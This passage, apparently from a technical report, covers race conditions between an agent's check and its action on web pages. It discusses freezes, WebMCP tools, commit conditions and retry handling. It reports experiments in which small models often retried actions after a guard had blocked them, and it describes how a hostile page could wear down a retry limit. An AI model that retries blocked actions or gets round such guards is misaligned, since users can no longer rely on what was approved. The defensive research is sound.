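In that version, though, Chrome returned these errors only if developers had switched on a setting. Without it, Chrome recorded that the target had changed or was covered, and clicked anyway. It also clicked if the element had moved out of its old area. None of the comparisons includes text, so a "buy" button that has stayed in place passes even if the price has changed.

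Chrome's error codes suggest that it checks some other actions more strictly. One code is for a page that changes before Chrome fills in the login details the user selected, so it covers the time the user spends choosing. Another is for a missing observation when the agent fills in a form, whereas a click could go ahead without one.

Some actions are hard to make atomic because they have several parts. Chromium's developers note that typing may consist of individual key presses, and some can succeed while others fail. A page could therefore pass a check before the first key press and change before the last. A drag has the same problem because it involves a press, a movement and a release.

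### Freezing part of a page

The other feature Jiang and colleagues propose is a short freeze of one region of the page, such as a single frame or the area around the click. The browser would hold back in that region DOM changes, new overlays and style changes that affect layout, while the rest of the page stayed usable. The agent's software would freeze the region, compare it with the earlier observation, click, and release it. If that took only about a tenth of a second, a person would hardly notice.

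The frozen region has to include everything the decision depends on. Freezing the area around a "buy" button doesn't stop the price from changing elsewhere on the page. The browser would also have to lift the freeze as it delivered the click, because most buttons work by changing something on the page. Jiang and colleagues didn't build or test either feature.

ABP, an open-source browser for agents, pauses pages for much longer, freezing their scripts and clock after each step until the agent is ready to act again. Its developer said on Hacker News that processor use fell to nearly zero during the pauses. ABP scored 90.5% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, and 85.51% on the hard ones. A reader asked for the score without freezing, but the developer's reply didn't give one. The results show that an agent can complete many real tasks on pages that are repeatedly paused, but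 without that comparison they don't show whether pausing helped.

Chen and Wang's runs with and without a pause are better evidence that pausing can help. One agent had to click a notification before it disappeared. It succeeded 96% of the time when the task paused for it, however short the time limit was. Without the pause, its success rate fell as the limit got shorter. On the reversing trading signal, another agent succeeded in every trial with a pause and in none without it.

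### When the server keeps going

The trading result also shows the main objection to freezing a page. Chen and Wang's pause stopped the whole simulated task, including the signal, but a browser can stop only its own copy of a page. On a real trading site, the market would keep moving while the frozen page displayed the old signal, so the agent could place the wrong trade. Checking the page again just before the click wouldn't catch the change, because the freeze would hide it.

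Software could unfreeze the page before acting, let it fetch new data, and then check it again. That would work for many prices, but it brings back some of the delay the freeze was meant to remove. A short freeze around the final check and click avoids most of the problem, because the page keeps updating while the agent plans. The server's price can still change in the last fraction of a second.

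Timers cause similar trouble. If a login code has 20 seconds left when the browser freezes the page, the countdown still shows 20 seconds when the page resumes, but the code may have expired on the server. A site may also end a session or drop a connection if the page stops responding. ABP's developer said on Hacker News' *Show HN* that it would be very hard for a page to detect the lost time without checking an outside clock. But many pages contact their servers regularly, so a lot of sites could potentially detect it.

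Long pauses can also break pages that depend on their scripts running on time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a general power to freeze pages would conflict with the responsiveness modern sites need. They address this by keeping the freeze brief, limiting it to one region, and using it only for actions that request it.

Other systems wait for the page to go quiet instead of stopping it:

- *ProgramDistill* (2026), a system that records how web applications behave, waits until no tracked network requests are outstanding and the DOM has stayed the same for 400 milliseconds. It gives up after 10 seconds and excludes recordings of pages that never settle.
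- *WEBSERV* (2025), an environment for training web agents, waits for a period without outstanding requests, such as 500 milliseconds. If the page doesn't become idle in time, it returns an explicit error.
- Chrome's agent also waits for the page to settle after an action, and starts waiting again if the page navigates (Chromium).

This stops an agent from basing its plan on a half-loaded page, and might have let it see the late advertisement on *Forbes*. But the page can still change once the agent starts planning, and a page with a live price feed may never settle.

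### Named functions instead of buttons

WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets a website offer named functions, called tools, to agents. An agent might call a tool named "checkout" instead of finding and clicking a series of controls. The site describes each tool's inputs in a machine-readable format. A site can write its tools in JavaScript or add annotations to an ordinary HTML form (Chrome for Developers, 2026). The tools run in the open page, where the user can see what happens.

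In late 2026, WebMCP was still experimental. Its specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, is a draft with editors from Microsoft and Google, and it isn't on the official path to becoming a web standard. Chrome began a public trial for websites in version 149. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* lists version 156 as the planned end of the trial and version 157 as the estimated release. Microsoft also ran a trial in Edge, set to expire on 17 November 2026 (Microsoft's *WebMCP*). In May, Google said that Gemini in Chrome would "soon support" WebMCP (Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026*, 2026).

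A tool call contains no screen coordinates, so a pop-up or a shifting layout can't redirect it to another button. A tool call might also prevent the purchase of a $700 ticket, depending on what inputs the site requires.

In Chromium's code, the action consists of the tool's name and its input arguments. Suppose an airline's tool takes only a flight number. The user approves a price of $500 and the agent calls the tool, but the call doesn't include the price, so the airline may charge $700. If the tool also takes a maximum price, the agent can send $600 as a commit condition, but the site still has to enforce it. WebMCP doesn't require sites to ask for such a limit.

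A tool's name can also be unclear. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a mailing-list message, gives the example of "finalizeCart", which could mean reviewing a shopping basket or paying for its contents. A user might approve a review and get a purchase, even though nothing changed between check and use.

The draft includes a function, requestUserInteraction(), that lets a running tool ask for the user's input. A ticket tool could use it to look up the current price, show it to the user, and buy only after the user agrees. The approved price would be much more recent than one from an earlier screenshot. But the page keeps running while the user decides, so the tool would have to check the price again before buying. In September 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) said the wider question of how to manage consent between the parties was still under discussion.

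Adoption is another limit. Developers of complex sites will probably have to rewrite some of their code to offer tools, and agents have to visit a site to find out whether it has any. On sites without tools, agents still have to use the page's buttons.

### Sites that don't cooperate

A hostile site can offer a misleading tool or none at all, so WebMCP protects users only when the site is honest and careful. Freezes and conditional clicks are more robust because the browser enforces them. A site could still stop the agent from finishing its task by changing the page repeatedly so that the condition always failed, but that wouldn't make the agent buy anything.

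However, the browser can check only what is on the page, and a dishonest shop can display "$500" while its script submits an order for $700. Every displayed fact would match, so the conditional click would go ahead. Irshad and colleagues' payment card would catch this if the outgoing request contained the amount. Amazon's order requests don't contain it, so on Amazon only the seller's server can check the price as it takes the payment.

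## Which changes should block an action, and what happens after a block

A seller's server can check the price against a buyer's limit in the same step as it takes the payment, but someone has to decide what else it should check. If it checks only the price, it will sell a ticket that stopped being refundable a minute ago, but if it refuses an order after any change to the ticket's record, it will turn buyers away over a new photograph. Database researchers were working on such checks by 1981, and in 2026 several groups tested them on agents' actions.

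### Checking at commit

Programs that share a database can protect themselves with locks, which keep others from changing a record while one program uses it. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, argued that much of this effort is wasted. If two programs each work on one of *n* records at random, they need a lock only about once in *n* transactions, but they pay for it every time. Their alternative, optimistic concurrency control, has three phases:

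1. The program reads what it needs and makes its changes on private copies, while the database keeps a list of everything it read.
2. When the program has finished, the database looks at the changes that others have committed since it started. If any of them touched something on the list, validation fails and the program starts again with fresh data.
3. If validation succeeds, the private copies replace the originals.

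Validation succeeds only if no other transaction has since changed an object that the program read. Jiang and colleagues' page monitor applies a similar test to the whole page, including parts the agent never used, and leaves a short gap before the click. In the simplest version of Kung and Robinson's method, no other transaction can commit between validation and the end of writing.

The web's version of this is the conditional request. A server labels each version of a resource with a tag, called an ETag, and a client that wants to change the resource sends the tag back in the If-Match header. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, say this is meant to prevent "lost updates", where one client overwrites another's work without seeing it. According to an early version of the rule in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, a server that finds no matching tag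 must not carry out the request and must return error 412, "Precondition Failed". A newer standard, announced by the RFC Editor (2022), replaced the 2014 document in June 2022 and still includes If-Match.

If-Match would suit the shared spreadsheet in DynWeb, Jiang and colleagues' benchmark. If the agent's edit carried the tag of the version it had read, the server could refuse to overwrite the colleague's entry. If-Match fits a ticket purchase less well, because the order goes to a checkout address and the tag belongs to the page that describes the ticket. An Internet-Draft by Jurkovikj, one author's proposal and not a standard, would make If-Match compulsory when agents change something on a server. The July 2026 version, IETF's *Agentic State Transfer* (2026), adds a second kind of tag for requests sent to a different address from the one the agent read.

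Some servers may also ignore the If-Match header. In February 2025, members of the HTTP working group's mailing list discussed whether the standard permits this. One member argued, in a passage included in a message from Strauss, that a "must" in such a rule binds only servers that support the field. An agent that sends If-Match to a server that doesn't support it gets an ordinary success message and no protection.

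### Three guards, sixteen operations

A tag shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this distinction matters for agents that manage computing infrastructure. It covered sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone access. None of them involves a web page, but the choice of what to check is the same for browser agents.

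In one operation, the agent promotes a data snapshot, marking it as ready for use, after reading that it has passed validation. Zheng and colleagues paired changes that make such an action wrong with changes that don't, and compared three guards. The any-change guard checks whether a counter for the whole database has changed, and the version guard checks whether the version number of the one record has changed. The commit condition directly checks that the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, policy permits the action, and the data are intact.

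| Change before the action | Any-change guard | Version guard | Commit condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit counter in the snapshot's record goes up | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone writes a note elsewhere in the system | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The experiment ran on the PostgreSQL database. Each guard was part of a single statement that updates the record only if the check holds, which leaves no gap between checking and updating. Every operation was tested twenty times in each of eleven situations: one with no change, five with a harmful change and five with a harmless one. A second program made each change at the worst possible moment. That gave 3,520 trials per guard, including 1,600 with a harmless change.

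| Guard | Unsafe actions (all trials) | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completion (all trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Separate check, then the write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any change | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Commit condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The 80% reflects the mix of tests, since four-fifths of the harmless changes touched the record whose version the guard compared. The condition's 74.4% understates the guard's performance, because in the remaining quarter of the trials the change had made the action wrong and the guard was right to refuse. The score also counts a trial as safely completed if the other program had already completed the task.

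How much a crude guard lowers the completion rate depends on how busy the system is. In separate runs, sixteen programs changed records at random times, and 70% of the changes were harmless. Checking the condition let 77.8% of attempts complete safely, compared with 33.5% for the version guard and 3.5% for the any-change guard.

Most browser wrappers today can manage only a separate check before the write. This check gave no protection when the change fell between the check and the write. In the runs with random timing, it let unsafe writes through in at most 0.2% of attempts, while in one of those runs 66.0% of unguarded writes were unsafe. A late check therefore removes nearly all the accidental risk, but it doesn't protect against someone who can reliably time a change to fall between the check and the write.

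Zheng and colleagues also tried a guard that asked a separate service for permission and then made a conditional write. Of all trials, 9.1% were unsafe because permission was withdrawn between the two steps. A browser agent whose guardrail is a separate model has a similar setup. Making its final click conditional on the page wouldn't fix this problem, because the wrapper would also have to confirm that permission had not been withdrawn.

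### What nobody wrote down

The 0% for commit conditions covers only the situations their writers anticipated. Zheng and colleagues tested five more hazards that the conditions didn't mention, and all five got through in every trial. For example, the rule for granting access required an approval but allowed it to be expired.

The cruder guards did better here. The version guard and the any-change guard each stopped three of the five, because those three altered the record in question. No guard caught the other two changes, which were in other tables. One was a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete, and the other was a quota that had run out.

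Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. Zheng and colleagues extended the rule for deleting a file to check for references too. The new rule worked when the reference was already in place. But when another program was still adding one, all 100 deletions went through, because the database could read the list of references from before the other program finished. Requiring both programs to take the same lock first fixed this and added about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical deletion. Similarly, a condition on the number of seats left would be reliable only if every program that sells seats followed the same procedure.

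### Version numbers that a model copies

A guard needs to know which version of the data the agent saw. The model can include the version number in its proposal, or the surrounding software can record the number when it serves the data. Zheng and colleagues compared these two methods on 3,456 proposals from three small models. When the guard used the model's number, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, compared with none when it used the recorded number.

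The fault arises when a model copies the version number incorrectly. Suppose it reads version 17 but writes 18. If a harmful change then moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the guard allows the action. Phi-4-mini wrote the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions were wrong. The Qwen and Gemma models copied more accurately, and at most 1.1% of their decisions were wrong.

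This error is easy to fix. The wrapper should store the observed price, the element's identity and the user's limit itself, and never ask the model to repeat them. A better model would reduce the error, but there is no reason to rely on one when software can store these values exactly.

### Rechecking only what a change affects

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ATR that checks a decision after a version change but doesn't automatically discard it. ATR records the conditions that justified an action and the data each condition depends on. When something changes, it tests only the conditions that the change could affect, then chooses one of four responses. In the paper's example, an agent with authority to refund up to £100 proposes an £80 refund for a faulty item and is waiting for approval.

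| What changes during the wait | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name | Refresh the name and go on |
| The agent's limit falls to £90 | Keep the decision |
| The item turns out not to be faulty | Make a new plan |
| The agent's limit falls to £50 | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block |

ATR gave the response its developers had specified in all 210,000 runs. A system that replanned after every version change did so needlessly in all 84,000 runs where the change was safe. But the runs repeat fifteen cases, and the same written rules served as both the system's conditions and the answer key, so the result shows only that the method works as designed when somebody has written the right conditions.

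Lyu and colleagues also tested incomplete records by randomly deleting the link between a critical fact and the action. With 1%, 5% and 10% of links missing, the system allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of unsafe actions, so nearly every missing link led to a mistake. If it is unclear which facts mattered, they recommend linking the decision to everything the agent read. This causes more rechecking, and it doesn't help if the condition itself is missing.

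Rechecking also leaves a gap before the action. ATR closes it by having the target system compare versions as it commits, but this catches only changes to what the target checks. In one test, the refund policy was stored outside the order record and changed after ATR's check. Comparing only the order's version let all 100 refunds through, while adding the policy's version to the same step blocked them all.

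### Holding the terms while a person decides

A recheck can protect the user but still waste their time, because an approval may be useless by the time it arrives. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) addresses this problem with MasuGate, which ties each policy check to the action it permits.

For example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits, and two of its agents each ask to transfer 1 credit from different accounts. Both requests pass the budget check, both transfers go ahead, and the team has spent 11 credits. Comparing the accounts would reveal no conflict, because the agents compete only for the budget. In a larger test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. Two designs that checked the budget and made the transfer in separate steps let through about 80 on average. MasuGate does both in one protected step, and it let through exactly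 50.

MasuGate can reserve part of the budget while a person decides whether to approve an action. Peng tested this by including a competing transfer during the wait. With a plain recheck, every pending approval was lost because the competing transfer always took the money first, while reservations preserved all of them. The 100% loss doesn't predict how often this would happen in practice, since the tests were designed to include a competitor, but reservations are a good remedy for anything scarce.

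In the driving-licence example, the site could hold the Tuesday slot for the forty minutes the user took to answer. The agent can't create such a hold by itself. A site that offers holds has to let them expire, or a few absent users could block the whole calendar.

### The $600 ticket under each guard

DynWeb's example of a plane ticket, seen at $500 with a $600 limit, shows how the three guards would behave in a browser. Web pages don't usually give each item a version number, so suppose the wrapper makes one by computing a short code from the part of the page that describes the ticket.

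| Change while the agent plans | Any-change guard | Version of the ticket's details | Condition: price at most $600 | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price rises to $700 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuse |
| The price rises to $550 | Refuses | Refuses | Buys | Buy |
| A banner at the top of the page changes | Refuses | Buys | Buys | Buy |
| The ticket becomes non-refundable | Refuses | Refuses | Buys | Ask the user |

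The condition is right in the first three rows. It is wrong in the last because the user never mentioned refunds, so the wrapper has nothing to test. Zheng and colleagues' five hazards got through for the same reason.

The two narrower guards can work together. The wrapper can block the action if the price exceeds $600 and have the agent recheck the page if any other ticket detail changes. A banner would then cause no delay, but a lost refund would trigger a recheck. This follows ATR's distinction between blocking an action and making a new plan, though nobody has tested the combination on web pages.

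The second row also depends on what the user agreed to. A standing instruction to spend up to $600 covers a price of $550. If the user instead pressed "approve" on a message showing a price of $500, the condition should be $500 or less, and at $550 the agent should ask again.

### Limits a dishonest seller can't change

All of these conditions take the price from the page, so they don't catch a seller who displays $500 and charges $700. If-Match wouldn't help either, because the seller's server issues the ETags and the seller controls whether it compares them.

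A payment limit works because someone other than the agent enforces it. Suppose the user gives the agent a card whose issuer declines any charge above $600. If the seller requests $700, the issuer checks the amount against the limit in the same step that would authorize the payment, so it declines the charge regardless of what the page displayed or when it changed.

However, the limit only restricts the amount of each charge. The seller could still charge $600 for a ticket advertised at $500, or take the money and send nothing. Two charges of $550 would also each pass unless the issuer limits the total too. Peng's budget example shows that to enforce a total, the issuer has to check the remaining balance and reduce it in a single step, or two simultaneous charges could both pass.

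Checking conditions on the page is still useful when there is a payment limit. Before the agent places the order, these checks catch changes that the page displays accurately. They can also cover the date or the flight number, which a card issuer never sees.

### Refusing by default

A check can pass, fail, or produce no answer. For the last case, the standard advice is Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 principle of "fail-safe defaults", which says a system should refuse an action unless it finds a reason to allow it. They argued that mistakes in such a system tend to show up quickly, because somebody can't do something they should be able to do. If a system allows actions by default, a mistake lets something through and may go unnoticed for a long time.

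Kung and Robinson's design follows this rule for slow programs. The database can keep only a limited record of past changes. If a program reads for so long that part of the record it needs is gone, validation fails, even though there may have been no conflict. Browser agents are slow in the same way, so a wrapper should also refuse the action if its log has overflowed or restarted.

ATR applies the rule too. In three tests where the code for checking a condition was unavailable, it blocked the action each time.

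The rule is harder to follow when a missing check looks like a successful one. If a server ignores If-Match, for example, the wrapper receives no error to trigger a refusal, so it can rely on the header only with servers already known to enforce it. Refusing an action can also have side effects, as Garfinkel found with Janus, so the wrapper needs to tell the agent that the action didn't happen.

### What to tell a blocked agent

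After a block, the agent should look at the page again and make a new decision. http.dev's *if match* gives the equivalent procedure for HTTP error 412, which is to fetch the current version, reapply the change, and send it with the new tag, because resending the original request will fail every time.

A worse mistake is to attach the new tag to the old decision. The request then passes the check, although nobody has considered whether it still makes sense. If the ticket now costs $700, an agent that refreshes its record of the page and clicks "buy" again without considering the new price has defeated the version guard.

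Zheng and colleagues tested how often agents try something like this. They blocked actions proposed by four small models after harmful changes, when repeating the action was never safe. They replayed each blocked proposal with four messages that gave the model different information about the block. The figures come from 1,839 blocked proposals.

| What the agent received | Share that tried the unsafe action again |
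|---|---|
| "The version changed", with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| "The version changed", with the current record | 26.6% |
| "A condition failed", with the current record | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed and its current value | 1.6% |

Current data and a statement that a condition had failed accounted for most of the drop in the retry rate. Naming the condition lowered it by another 3.6 points, less than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference. Results varied widely between models. Llama-3.2-3B tried again in 96.5% of cases after the least informative message and in 4.6% after the most informative one. Larger models may do better with poor messages, but the experiment didn't include any.

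A good message saves time and reduces the number of unsafe attempts the agent makes, but the guard still has to stop any that remain. For the ticket, "the price is now $700 and the limit is $600" is much more useful than "the page has changed". The wrapper should build the message from the values it has checked, because copying from the page would give a hostile site another way to send text to the model.

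### Retries and pages that never settle

Some pages change so often that a strict guard would never let the agent act. Suppose changes arrive at random, once every *m* seconds on average, and the agent needs *T* seconds to plan. The chance that a round of planning passes without any change is e<sup>−*T*/*m*</sup>, so under an any-change guard the agent needs on average

e<sup>*T*/*m*</sup>

rounds before it can act. With ten seconds of planning and a change every ten seconds, that is 2.7 rounds. With a change every two seconds it is about 148 rounds, or nearly 25 minutes. If only one change in fifty concerns the ticket, a guard that watches the ticket alone needs about 1.1 rounds on the same page.

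In databases, a long transaction can similarly fail validation again and again, which Kung and Robinson called starvation. Their solution was to count the failures and, if a transaction kept failing, run it once more while no other transaction could write to the database. A browser agent can't stop a website from changing, so it can't do this. A site that keeps changing can therefore prevent the agent from finishing indefinitely, whether or not its operator intends to.

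To limit the damage, the wrapper should count refusals across the whole task, so that an agent can't restart the count by choosing a slightly different button, and hand the task back to the user after a few refusals. It also needs a time limit. The agent shouldn't retry when a failure will clearly repeat, such as when a login code lasts five seconds and the agent takes ten.

A wrapper must not let an action through because it has reached its retry limit. If it allows the fourth attempt after three refusals, a hostile page can bypass the guard by causing three harmless changes first.

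### When to interrupt the user

Jiang and colleagues' monitor alerts the user each time it cancels an action. On a busy page, most of those alerts would concern harmless changes. If one action in a thousand meets a harmful change, and the monitor catches every harmful change but also blocks 5% of safe actions, the user would receive about 51 alerts per 1,000 actions, 50 of them false. After a few dozen false alerts, the user may well dismiss the real one without reading it.

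The figures are only illustrative, but they show why the false-block rate matters for safety as well as convenience. In Zheng and colleagues' busiest runs, the version guard blocked 45.5% of all attempts because of harmless changes, which is too many for anyone to review sensibly.

The agent can resolve most blocks without involving the user. If it checks again and finds the same ticket at the same price under a new banner, it can continue under the existing approval. The user needs to be told when the approved terms have changed, the agent has used up its retries, or the wrapper can't determine what happened.

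### When the outcome is unknown

Suppose an agent clicks "buy" on a ticket and the connection times out. The order may never have reached the seller, or the seller may have taken the money and the reply never reached the agent. Refusing by default can't resolve this uncertainty, because the purchase may already have gone through. If the wrapper assumes it failed and tries again, the user may end up with two tickets.

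Zheng and colleagues' harmful situations include one in which a write has taken effect but the agent's view of the record doesn't yet show it. Their commit conditions therefore require that the effect isn't already in place. When they removed that requirement and replayed the models' proposals, 4.0% of the decisions led to an unsafe write. Checking for a marker left by the agent's own requests was a poor substitute, because it missed jobs that somebody else had completed.

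Online services often use an idempotency key, a unique code that the client sends with a request, so that the server carries out repeated copies only once. Peng suggests a fuller procedure for outside services, in which the software records the intended action and its code before sending anything, then keeps the money set aside until it knows the result. Peng leaves designing and testing this procedure to future work. Lyu and colleagues say ATR doesn't solve the problem either.

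A browser agent has fewer options, because the site's script usually writes the request and the agent can't add a code to it. Before trying again, the agent can look for the order in the account's history or for a confirmation email. If it finds neither, the order may still be processing, so it is safest not to retry the purchase and to tell the user the outcome is unknown.

### Checking afterwards and going back

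Software can also check an action after it has happened. Jiang and colleagues suggest having a language model compare the new page with what the agent meant to do, and having the agent replan if they don't match. This would catch the click that opened an advertisement on *Forbes*, where the agent can go back without harm. The check needs another observation and another model call for each action, and its result may differ from one run to the next.

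Agents also have trouble undoing their mistakes. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had gone wrong on desktop tasks. Agents finished more tasks when the researchers restored the computer to an earlier point in the task than when the agents started over, especially if they had only a few attempts. Left alone, the agents seldom tried to go back. Successful recoveries rose more than tenfold when the researchers gave them an explicit instruction and a state to return to, so the agents had an ability to recover that they mostly didn't use. A poor attempt at recovery could also make things worse.

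Bang and colleagues found that a screenshot is a poor guide to whether a recovery has worked, because it can look the same as before even when a hidden file differs. They therefore also replayed the remaining steps of the task and checked whether the result was correct. An agent can't run that test on a real purchase without buying something. Pressing "back" after an accidental order brings up the earlier page, which still shows the ticket for sale at $500, but the order stands until the seller cancels it.
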